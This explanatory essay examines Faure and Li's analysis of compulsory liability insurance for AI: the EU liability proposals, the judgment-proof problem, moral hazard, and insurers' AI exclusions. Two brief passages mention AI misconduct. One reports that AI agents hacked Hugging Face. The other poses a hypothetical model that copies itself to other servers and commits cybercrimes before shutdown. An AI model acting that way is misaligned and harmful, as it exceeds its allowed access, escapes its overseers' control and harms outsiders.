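# Faure and Li on compulsory insurance for AI liability

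## What did the EU propose, and what did Faure and Li ask about it?

Liability insurance pays what the insured owes to people they have harmed. Almost every country requires drivers to have some form of it. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a similar requirement for operators of high-risk artificial intelligence (AI), meaning those who control the operation of AI systems that the law would class as especially dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, Faure and Li (2022) asked whether economic analysis supports such a requirement. Their article appeared in the Journal of European Tort Law in May 2022 (volume 13, issue 1, pages 1–24), while the EU was still deciding how its liability law should treat AI.

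Michael Faure held chairs in comparative law at Maastricht University and in law and economics at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Shu Li was a postdoctoral researcher in law and artificial intelligence at the University of Helsinki. Other scholars had already written extensively about who should be liable for AI harm, so Faure and Li focused on who wants insurance, who can supply it, and when society has reason to require it. Politicians tend to consider liability and insurance together because they hesitate to create a far-reaching liability that nobody can insure. Faure and Li accept that policymaking works this way but argue that liability rules and insurance rules have different goals. They conclude that the law should require financial security (insurance, a bank guarantee, a bond or some other assurance of payment) only where an activity may cause serious damage that the liable party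 could not pay for.

### The restaurant robot

Liability law compensates victims and gives people a financial reason to be careful. Under negligence, or fault-based liability, an injurer pays only if they took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if they took the required care. Many European countries already apply strict liability to cars, hazardous activities and animals.

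Faure and Li illustrate the role of insurance with a restaurant robot that serves plates, using data about its surroundings to decide when to move and when to set down or clear a dish. If the robot collapses and spills expensive food on the carpet, the owner loses the food and the carpet. First-party insurance, which a person or firm buys against its own losses, would cover this. If the plates instead fall on a guest, ruining her dress and burning her skin, the owner may owe her compensation. Liability insurance would cover that, and it is also called third-party insurance because the money goes to someone outside the insurance contract.

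Whether the owner wants either kind depends on risk aversion. A risk-averse person would rather pay a small, certain premium than face a small chance of a ruinous loss. Faure and Li say the strength of that preference depends on the size of the possible loss and on the owner's assets. An owner with reasonable reserves can replace a carpet but may still fear a very large loss. That owner can buy excess cover, which in their example starts at €100,000. On a loss of €250,000, the owner would pay the first €100,000 and the insurer the rest. The premium is much lower than for full cover because the insurer never pays the small claims. The risk of burns is harder to dismiss than the risk of a damaged carpet, because damages for personal injury can include a sum for suffering that nobody can predict with much confidence.

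None of this matters for the guest's claim unless the owner is liable, which depends on what caused the accident. If bad software design made the robot fall, the guest would most likely have to claim from the developer, and the owner would have no liability to insure. If the software was sound and the developer had maintained it, but the owner ignored explicit instructions or used the robot for something it was not built to do, the owner is probably liable and has a reason to want insurance. Some legal systems might let the guest sue the restaurant even over a software flaw and leave the owner to recover the money from the developer, in which case a blameless owner would be liable too. So who needs liability insurance for AI depends on the liability rule, which the EU was trying to write.

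### The proposals of 2019 and 2020

In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set up the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the group recommended strict liability for operators whose technology runs outside private settings and may typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. Where a system has more than one operator, the group would have placed strict liability on the one with more control over the risk.

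The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought compulsory insurance was more suitable when the potential harm was more frequent or severe and the operator was less likely to be able to pay victims itself. It warned against requiring insurance automatically for an activity, because an operator may have enough money of its own and insurers may refuse to cover a technology with no track record. If insurers refused, a law that demanded proof of insurance would keep the technology out of use. The group mentioned other financial securities as a possible solution, citing a 2006 article by Faure. Faure had therefore contributed to this debate before he and Li wrote about it in 2022.

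The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a non-binding resolution that asked the Commission to propose a law and included a draft of it. Parliament passed the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

Article 3 of the draft distinguishes frontend operators from backend operators. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation, as the restaurant owner does. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, as a company that runs the robot's software remotely might. The article also defines high risk as a significant potential for an autonomously operating system to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected".

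Under Article 4(1), the operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable for any harm it caused. Under Article 4(3), operators could not escape liability by arguing that they took due care or that the system acted on its own. Only force majeure, an outside event beyond anyone's control, would excuse them. Article 4(4) would require frontend operators to insure the operation of the system, and backend operators to insure their services, for enough to cover the compensation that the draft provides for. Compulsory insurance already held under other laws would count if it covered those amounts, and so would "voluntary corporate insurance funds". The European Parliament took the EU's motor insurance rules as its model.

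Article 5 caps compensation at €2 million for death or personal injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that leads to a verifiable economic loss. One of the draft's recitals presents these as limits for a single victim, but Article 5(2) applies them to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system, and reduces each payment in proportion. If one malfunction injured ten people with claims of €400,000 each, the claims would total €4 million and each person would receive €200,000. The amount to insure per accident was therefore modest, although victims of personal injury would have had 30 years to claim.

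Article 8 keeps fault-based liability for all other AI but reverses the burden of proof, so the operator must show that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed available updates. These operators do not have to carry insurance. Article 11 makes multiple operators jointly and severally liable, so a victim could demand the whole sum from any one of them.

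The draft did not settle which systems would count as high-risk, because the annex meant to list them exhaustively was blank. The Commission was to fill it in and review it at least every six months. The recitals contrast a system that endangers strangers in a public square with one used on particular people who have usually agreed to it, as in surgery or a demonstration in a small shop. On that reasoning, a serving robot, whose likely victims are diners who chose to sit near it, might well have been exempt from the duty to insure. The European Parliament conceded that technology autonomous enough to qualify was "still very rare". The AI Act, a separate EU law on AI safety that the Commission proposed in April 2021, also has a category of high-risk AI, but it defines the category differently and has its own list. As Faure and Li note, that list included software for recruiting staff.

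### What became of the proposals

The European Commission replied to the Parliament on 28 September 2022, four months after the article came out, with the *AI Liability Directive*, a much smaller proposal that covered only fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had led to the system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

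The officials had compared three options. The first was only to ease the burden of proof. The second added strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for AI uses with a particular risk profile, which is close to what the Parliament had asked for. The third, which they chose, was to ease the burden of proof first, collect data on incidents, and consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a later review. The European Commission said it was waiting because national legal traditions differ and because AI products that could endanger the life, health or property of the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market". The public consultation had drawn 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate.

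The reduced proposal also failed. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, talks paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024 a study for the Parliament recommended replacing the text with a broader regulation on liability for software. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it meant to withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to present a new text or try another approach. The announcement came just after a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The EAPIL's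 *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025, following a Commission meeting on 16 July. The withdrawal also ended the planned review of compulsory insurance.

A companion proposal did become law. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and holds manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. It covers AI and other software, and lets victims recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification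 or update after the changeover may bring a product under the new ones. This matters for AI because developers keep updating it after sale.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law. Twelve states had draft legislation, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the firm could find. As of 5 December, four days before the deadline, a uniform start across the EU looks unlikely.

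Once the national laws are in place, the restaurant guest will have a better claim if defective software made a newly sold robot fall, because she can seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Damage to her dress will count whatever the dress cost. If the owner misused the robot, she still depends on the ordinary tort law of the country where she was dining. The directive does not require the manufacturer or the owner to buy insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover the wider liability.

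The Parliament discussed AI liability again on 22 October 2026, in a debate on a global framework for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split among the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Faure and Li had called self-learning, autonomous machines "to a large extent still rather futuristic", but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive,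 Sam Altman, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can conduct cyberattacks unaided.

In Stanciuc's account, the two sides disagree about whether AI companies should be liable under new rules at all, and compulsory insurance does not come up. Even if Agius Saliba got the 2022 text back unchanged, compulsory insurance would only be a question for a later review.

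## Why might a state compel AI firms to insure?

Lawyers usually defend compulsory insurance as a way to protect victims, who are not fully compensated when an injurer causes more harm than it can pay for. Economists add that such an injurer also takes too little care, because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for. They call this the judgment-proof problem, an idea Faure and Li take from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell pointed out that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

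### How thin assets reduce care

Suppose a firm runs an AI system that may cause an accident with harm L. The firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L.

Under strict liability the firm owes L after any accident, but it cannot pay more than its assets, A. If A is smaller than L, a firm that cares only about its average cost will minimise

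x + p(x)A.

When a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, extra care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm takes too little care. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Faure gave a numerical example of the problem in 2006. An accident would cause harm of 1,000,000, and the optimal care against it costs 10,000. The injurer owns only 200,000, so it treats the accident as a loss of 200,000 and spends 2,000 on care, the optimal amount for a harm of that size.

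With a formula for p(x), we can calculate how many more accidents follow and who bears the cost. The example below uses Faure's harm and assets, in euros, but its formula and results are invented for illustration. It sets p(x) = 100/x for x of at least 100, so doubling the spending on care halves the risk. The cost to society is lowest when the firm spends €10,000 on care, which gives an accident probability of 1%, an expected harm of €10,000 and a total cost of €20,000. The uninsured firm instead minimises x + 20,000,000/x and spends about €4,472. This raises the accident probability to 2.24% and the total cost to society to about €26,833.

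Without insurance, the firm's own cost is only about €8,944, half of it care and half expected liability. If an insurer offered full cover at a fair premium (one equal to the expected payout) that depended on the firm's care, the firm would spend €10,000 on care and €10,000 on the premium. Society would be almost €7,000 better off, but the firm would be about €11,000 worse off, so it will not insure unless the law compels it. The uninsured firm will also run any system worth more than €8,944 to it, although running the system costs society €20,000 even when the firm spends €10,000 on care.

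Risk aversion changes this less than one might expect. Shavell found that a risk-averse injurer buys no cover if its assets are below a critical level, and above that level buys full cover, provided the insurer can observe its care. Faure and Li, citing a 1996 article by P.-J. Jost, say instead that the injurer will insure up to the amount of its own assets. In the example, that would waste money. A policy for €200,000 would pay the victim €200,000, but the firm would still owe €800,000 and lose everything it had anyway. Shavell acknowledged that partial cover can be sensible when accidents vary in size, so Faure and Li's description may fit a firm that faces many moderate claims, but it does not fit one whose main risk is a single very large accident.

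### Strict liability and negligence

A firm gains more from taking care under negligence than under strict liability, because the required care frees it from liability altogether instead of only making a payment less likely. Shavell concluded that limited assets are less of a problem under negligence. Faure went further in 2006 and claimed that insolvency is a problem under negligence only when the required care costs more than the injurer owns. The injurer in his example, who owns 200,000, would therefore spend the full 10,000 on care.

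This is too optimistic. In the euro example, the firm can spend €10,000 on care and escape liability, or be careless and pay €8,944 on average. It will be careless, even though its assets are twenty times the cost of the required care. A firm with assets A pays 20√A on average if it is careless, which reaches €10,000 only when its assets reach €250,000. Strict liability needs assets of €1,000,000 to produce the same care, so negligence does work better when the firm may be insolvent, but Faure's threshold of €10,000 is far too low. The same problem arises in his own example, where the injurer will pay the extra 8,000 for full care only if the accident probability at the lower level of care is above 4%, because otherwise full care saves it no more than 8,000 in expected liability.

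Shavell's own condition compares how well off the injurer would be after paying for the required care with the best it could do by being negligent. An injurer that cannot afford the care will be negligent, and one that can afford it may still be. The level of assets at which compliance begins is below the full harm, as €250,000 is here.

Shavell also assumed that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can induce more care than negligence if care costs money. A firm that may go bankrupt in effect gets a discount on such spending, because it would lose the money anyway if an accident bankrupted it. In the euro example, the discount hardly matters. The firm still spends €4,472 under strict liability, and the threshold under negligence rises to about €255,000.

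The European Parliament chose strict liability in its 2020 draft, so it had good reason to require some guarantee of payment from operators with few assets.

### What the insurer can see

A firm that is legally required to buy insurance may take less care because someone else will pay for the harm it causes, a problem known as moral hazard. Faure and Li respond that an insurer who must bear the whole loss will monitor the firm, set conditions and charge careless customers more.

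Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that insurance can strengthen the incentive to take care when the insurer observes care. An uninsured person with $100,000 in assets gains $100 on average by lowering the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that depends on care, the same person would save $500 on the premium by making the same improvement.

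If the insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes, it cannot charge a careful firm less, so full cover removes every financial reason to be careful. The firm in the euro example would spend only the minimum of €100 on care, and an accident would be certain. A fair premium would therefore be €1 million, five times what the firm owns.

Insurers can limit the damage with a deductible, a part of each loss that the insured must pay. With a deductible of €100,000, the firm has €100,000 at stake and spends about €3,162 on care. This is better than nothing but worse than leaving the firm uninsured:

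| The firm's situation | Spending on care | Accident probability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully insured, insurer observes care | €10,000 | 1% | €20,000 |
| Uninsured | €4,472 | 2.24% | €26,833 |
| Insured with a €100,000 deductible, insurer cannot observe care | €3,162 | 3.16% | €34,785 |

A bigger deductible would help, but it cannot usefully exceed what the firm has left after paying the premium. Shavell found that any amount of cover reduces care when the insurer cannot observe how careful the policyholder is. This holds even for someone whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance, because the premium leaves them with less to lose. A person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium can lose only the remaining $170,000.

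Faure and Li also mention experience rating, which means raising the premium of customers who have caused losses. It works well for frequent small accidents but comes too late for a rare disaster, because most firms will have a clean record until the disaster happens. So the insurer of a dangerous AI system would have to rely mainly on inspecting the firm and setting conditions, and it is uncertain whether insurers know enough about AI to do that. Faure warned in 2006 that compulsory insurance laws often forbid deductibles to protect victims, which leaves insurers with monitoring alone.

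### Evidence from motor insurance

Faure and Li, like the Parliament, cite compulsory motor insurance as a good example, but the evidence on whether it makes drivers careful is less encouraging.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made car insurance compulsory. People may buy insurance because their roads are dangerous, so comparing death rates with the share of uninsured drivers would be misleading. They therefore used the new laws as an instrumental variable, a source of changes in insurance that drivers had not chosen. They left out states and years with no-fault rules, which restrict lawsuits between drivers, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

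Compulsory car insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point drop in that share. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the rise to moral hazard among people who bought insurance only because they had to.

However, the results were mixed when they directly measured the laws' effect on deaths. Their main estimate was that deaths fell, but their estimate for the four years around each law was that deaths rose, and neither was statistically significant. They suggest that people who kept driving without insurance, now illegally, became more careful and offset some of the harm. That is plausible, but the 2% figure depends on how deaths changed when states passed these laws, so the mixed results make it less reliable.

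Drivers who drive less carefully because they are insured also put their own lives at risk. An AI operator usually risks only money and reputation, so moral hazard could be worse. But an insurer can inspect a company more thoroughly than it can watch a motorist. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds better results in environmental liability, citing Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though he says it did not fund the research.

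### Requiring assets, or banning insurance

A state could keep poorer firms out of an activity instead of making them insure. A minimum asset requirement bars anyone who owns less than a certain amount. This excludes those with the least reason to be careful without weakening anyone else's incentives, but it also excludes firms that could cover the average harm they cause. Shavell gave the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and a worst case of several million. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out owners who would gladly pay $100,000 for the right to operate.

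In 2005 Shavell compared an asset requirement with a duty that people could meet with insurance, their own assets or a mixture. This duty is close to the broad one that Faure and Li prefer. The best such duty is always better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care people take, but either may be better if they cannot.

One of his examples shows how an asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance. An accident causes harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 lowers its probability from 15% to 10%. Half the injurers own 20 and half own 50, and each gains either 5 or 13 from the activity. If the law requires assets of 50, only the richer injurers may take part, and they take care because it reduces their expected liability by 2.5. If the law also accepts insurance, the poorer injurers can take part by buying it. They take no care, and those who take part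 cause expected harm of 15 for a gain of at most 13. The state could keep them out by raising the required amount to about 87, but the richer injurers would then have to insure too. After paying the premium, they would have too little left to lose for care to be worthwhile.

Shavell's analysis treats injurers as individuals, but he noted two differences for firms. A firm can often borrow against its expected profits, so the premium is less likely to keep a worthwhile business out of the market. And if the likely victims are the firm's own customers, compulsory cover tends to do more harm than good, since customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. That reasoning is weaker for the guest in Faure and Li's restaurant, who probably does not know how often serving robots fall over, and it does not apply to a passer-by hit by a delivery robot.

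A state could even ban liability insurance. Risk-averse people who would have insured must either be more careful or give up the activity. Shavell noted that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make people careless, and that nobody can insure against criminal fines. He thought a ban might help where most injurers have very little compared with the harm they could do, and where most of them should not be engaged in the activity anyway. In other cases, he suspected that a ban would deter too much. For AI, a ban would also limit victims' compensation to what the injurer's own assets could cover.

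Direct safety regulation, such as the AI Act, avoids the problem of limited assets because firms must take precautions before they operate. But it depends on officials knowing which precautions to demand. It also does not charge firms for the harm that remains after they comply, so they may still run too many risky systems.

The case for liability insurance is weaker than it looks if the main aim is to pay victims. Shavell cited a survey of the US tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. First-party insurance could pay victims without a lawsuit, but potential victims or taxpayers would have to fund it, and it would give AI firms no reason to be careful.

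### When insurance could make frontier AI safer

Trout applies these ideas to frontier AI companies, the few that develop the most capable models. He asks when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. Firms must first be taking too little care, because if they already took the right amount, insurance could only make them less careful. The insurer's efforts to reduce harm must also outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. How likely this is depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organised.

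Besides the judgment-proof problem, Trout describes several others that need correcting: a race for market share, safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it, overconfident founders, and companies that may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. Fair premiums alone would not fix the race, because firms would still weigh safety against speed as before. An insurer would have to do more, for instance by paying for safety research, enforcing safety codes or refusing cover. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes, but Trout calls such cooperation the exception.

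He expects the greatest benefit for rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to outsiders. His example is a model that, during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Outsiders, unlike customers, can't punish a company for an unsafe product by buying elsewhere.

One objection to treating such companies as judgment-proof is that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout discusses work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who made this point in 2017. A promising AI company therefore has more to lose than its present assets. It may take more care than the simple formula predicts, perhaps even too much, if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it may take less if the main threat is falling behind its competitors.

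Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear by itself. He proposes a duty to insure only against catastrophes, one that encourages a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. Ideally its customers would own it, making it a mutual. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a firm sets up to cover only itself.

The single insurer is the most debatable part. Faure argued in 2006 that an insurer without competitors can charge high premiums, so it has less reason to match them to each customer's behaviour. A mutual insurer has less to gain from overcharging its members. But AI developers would then own the insurer that is supposed to discipline them, and they might all prefer lenient rules.

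### Ignorance as a reason for compulsion

Some firms may go without insurance because they underestimate the risk. In 2006 Faure accepted this as a second ground for compulsory liability insurance, if evidence showed that most injurers greatly underestimate the harm they may cause or their chance of being liable. Even then, he wanted the state to try informing them first. If they understood the risk and still declined insurance, forcing them to buy it for their own good would be paternalistic.

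In the 2022 article, Faure and Li use a similar argument only for first-party insurance against natural disasters, which people find hard to imagine in advance. For AI liability, they rely on insolvency. Trout's point about overconfident founders revives the older argument, which could apply even to a company with ample assets, where the judgment-proof problem does not arise. But Faure's test requires evidence that firms misjudge the risk. If an AI company thinks a risk is small and an insurer demands a high premium, the company may be overconfident, or the insurer may be charging extra because it knows too little about AI.

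## Can insurers cover harm caused by AI?

Compulsory insurance can work only if somebody sells it. Faure and Li set out the conditions under which insurers can cover a risk, and in 2022 they doubted that AI met them. Since then, specialised insurers have introduced AI policies, while many large American insurers have asked permission to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

### The conditions of insurability

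An insurer needs a large pool of customers with similar risks. If it covers thousands of restaurants that use robots, it can predict roughly how many guests the robots will burn this year, though not at which restaurants, and pay for those accidents out of everyone's premiums.

An insurer needs to know how likely an accident is and how much it will cost. Multiplying the two gives the fair premium, to which the insurer adds its expenses. Insurers usually estimate the probability from past claims, but a new technology has few of them. Models can fill part of the gap. An insurer that is still unsure of the probability or the size of a loss may charge extra or refuse cover. Faure and Li call this insurer ambiguity, citing a 1993 article by Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros.

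Finally, the insurer must control moral hazard and adverse selection. Adverse selection means that insurance tends to attract the worst risks when the insurer cannot tell good risks from bad. To counter it, the insurer must identify safer customers and charge them less.

An invented example shows how ambiguity and adverse selection can combine. Three equally large groups of firms run AI systems that may cause €1 million of harm. Every firm could pay that sum itself, but would pay up to 30% more than its expected loss to insure against the risk.

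| Group | Yearly accident probability | Expected loss | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.8% | €8,000 | €10,400 |
| Middle | 1.0% | €10,000 | €13,000 |
| Riskiest | 1.2% | €12,000 | €15,600 |

An insurer that cannot tell the groups apart but trusts its figures charges every firm the average expected loss, €10,000, and they all buy. If the insurer is unsure of its figures and adds 20%, the premium is €12,000 and the safest firms leave. The remaining firms have an average expected loss of €11,000, so the insurer raises the premium to €13,200, and the middle group leaves too. Only the riskiest firms stay, and they pay €14,400.

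Neither problem alone would have made the safer firms leave. If the insurer could tell the groups apart, it could add 20% to each group's fair premium and keep them all. A legal duty to insure would also stop the safer firms from leaving, but they would subsidise the riskier ones, and everyone would still pay the extra 20%.

### Why Faure and Li doubted that AI qualified

An insurer pricing liability insurance has to predict how courts will rule as well as how often machines will fail. When Faure and Li wrote, the EU had not settled which developers and operators would be liable, and it was unclear how anyone would prove that an AI system had caused a particular harm. An insurer covering the restaurant owner would not have known whether to charge for the owner's mistakes alone or for software faults as well.

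Insurers also knew little about how their customers used AI, and finding out is expensive. With liability insurance, they can't know in advance who will be harmed. If a restaurant uses a robot, for example, the insurer can inspect the carpet the robot might damage, but not the dress of a Friday-night guest who hasn't arrived yet. Few insurers offered AI cover, which tends to raise premiums.

Some of the EU's proposals would have made prediction harder. The Parliament's draft covered significant immaterial harm, and Faure and Li imagine an operator facing claims that its advertising system had discriminated against people. Insurers would have had no history of such awards. Policymakers also considered abolishing the development-risk defence, which protects a producer from liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Without it, insurers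 would have had to price dangers that no one yet knew about. The new Product Liability Directive kept the defence, though it lets member states depart from it.

Faure and Li also worried about the burden of proof. They could understand making defendants prove they had not been careless, although they thought this might amount to strict liability in practice. They saw more danger in making defendants prove that their system had not caused the harm. Victims often cannot see how an AI system reached its output, but often the developer and the operator cannot either, so a firm that had taken every sensible precaution could lose because nobody knew what had happened.

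Suppose a hospital must compensate patients who get worse after it uses an AI diagnostic tool, unless it can prove that the tool was not the cause. Out of 100 such patients, the tool harmed 20. If the hospital can prove that the tool was not the cause for only half of the other 80, it pays for 60 patients, three times as many as the tool harmed, and the fair premium triples. To calculate that premium, the insurer would need to know how often patients get worse for any reason and how often the evidence is missing. Faure and Li feared that such a rule would discourage useful technology and make it uninsurable.

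### What the new EU laws changed

Li and Faure (2025) return to the subject in *The insurability of AI-related risks*, written after the EU adopted the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive. They find that these laws could both help and hinder insurers. As Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) summarise in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, legal definitions of terms such as AI, presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm, and legal obligations on firms should make liability more certain and reduce adverse selection and moral hazard. But Li and Faure also warn that the new rules can make risks harder to foresee by adding legal and causal uncertainty and creating new adverse selection and moral hazard problems.

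Faure and Li can welcome presumptions without contradicting their worry in 2022, because the directive's presumptions apply only under certain conditions and defendants can rebut them. The presumptions also help an insurer predict who is likely to lose when evidence is missing, even if that outcome is expensive. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) told liability insurers to expect "a higher exposure" under the directive. An insurer can charge for a rise in claims if it can predict it, but has reason to refuse cover if it cannot.

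The AI Act may prove more useful to insurers, because firms that must document their systems and manage their risks can show insurers how they have done so. But insurers will have to wait, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

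European insurers opposed making insurance compulsory. Their trade body, Insurance Europe, argued in its response to the proposed AI Liability Directive that compulsory insurance "can only work for mature and homogeneous markets", and that AI liability was far from being one. Actuarial Post's *Insurance Europe paper on liability and AI* reports a similar warning about removing exemptions from liability or changing the burden of proof. The insurers' argument agrees with Faure and Li's reasoning, but insurers also have a commercial interest in narrow liability and in choosing their own customers.

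### What businesses want

Jia and colleagues tested demand with a survey in February 2025. It covered 600 people with a say over their organisation's insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. All of them used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in their business and had bought or renewed business insurance in the past three years. The Geneva Association, a think tank whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, published the study in October 2025.

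More than 90% of survey respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Respondents did not have to pay the premiums they said they would accept, and the sample left out firms that do not use generative AI or have no insurance. Many respondents may also have misunderstood their existing cover, since more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed it included generative AI.

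Respondents most often wanted to insure against cybersecurity risks, followed by liability to customers and suppliers. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay 10% more, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large firms. Jia and colleagues suggest that small firms are more sensitive to cost and see less risk. The judgment-proof problem would produce the same pattern, and if it contributes, voluntary insurance will be least common among the firms least able to compensate victims.

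Demand was also higher among firms that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures, which Jia and colleagues read as a sign of possible adverse selection. This would be a problem only if insurers could not tell which firms were riskier. An insurer can ask how often a firm uses AI, but it will find it harder to learn how carefully the staff check the AI's output.

### How generative AI scores

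Jia and colleagues then scored generative AI on nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five are actuarial: whether losses occur at random, the maximum possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, and how much the customer knows that the insurer does not. Two are market criteria: adequate premiums and acceptable limits on cover. The last two concern whether the insurance is consistent with public policy and with the law.

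By CSIS's count, generative AI failed three criteria, had some difficulty with five and passed one comfortably. According to the Geneva Association, it did worst on maximum loss, average loss and the gap in information. Jia and colleagues call the scoring subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion. They also think that older kinds of AI, which perform narrow tasks such as classification, are relatively insurable. A serving robot may therefore be easier to insure than a chatbot.

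CSIS lists three losses to show how unstable the average loss is: C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million for a deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and $1.5 billion for a copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes such losses to the same underlying failure, AI confidently producing false content. But fraudsters made the deepfake, and Anthropic's settlement was over copyright. An insurer could price these as separate risks, as it does with fire and theft.

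### Exclusions and new policies

The clearest signs that insurers are retreating from AI risk come from the United States. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability cover. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage under product cover.

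More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's allegation alone. Berkley's exclusion would also apply to claims involving a serving robot that generates no content, which the ISO exclusions might not reach.

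A filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG obtained that permission but has no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the rise in filings probably means insurers will use the exclusions soon. Until then, the number of filings is a poor guide to how many businesses have lost cover.

CSIS also overstates the retreat with a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Most kinds of insurance aren't meant to cover most of these risks. Employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to cover patent infringement. Even if every risk had one kind of policy that fully covered it, 98 combinations would still count as excluded. The table is also adapted from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, well before the new exclusions.

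A small market for AI policies has developed. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays out if a system exceeds an error rate agreed between the insurer and the customer. This partly makes up for the lack of past claims, because tests can show how often a system errs. It probably suits narrow tasks with a right answer, such as screening mortgage applications, better than open-ended ones. Some of the cover on the market is first-party, meaning that it pays for the customer's own losses, so it would not help an injured guest.

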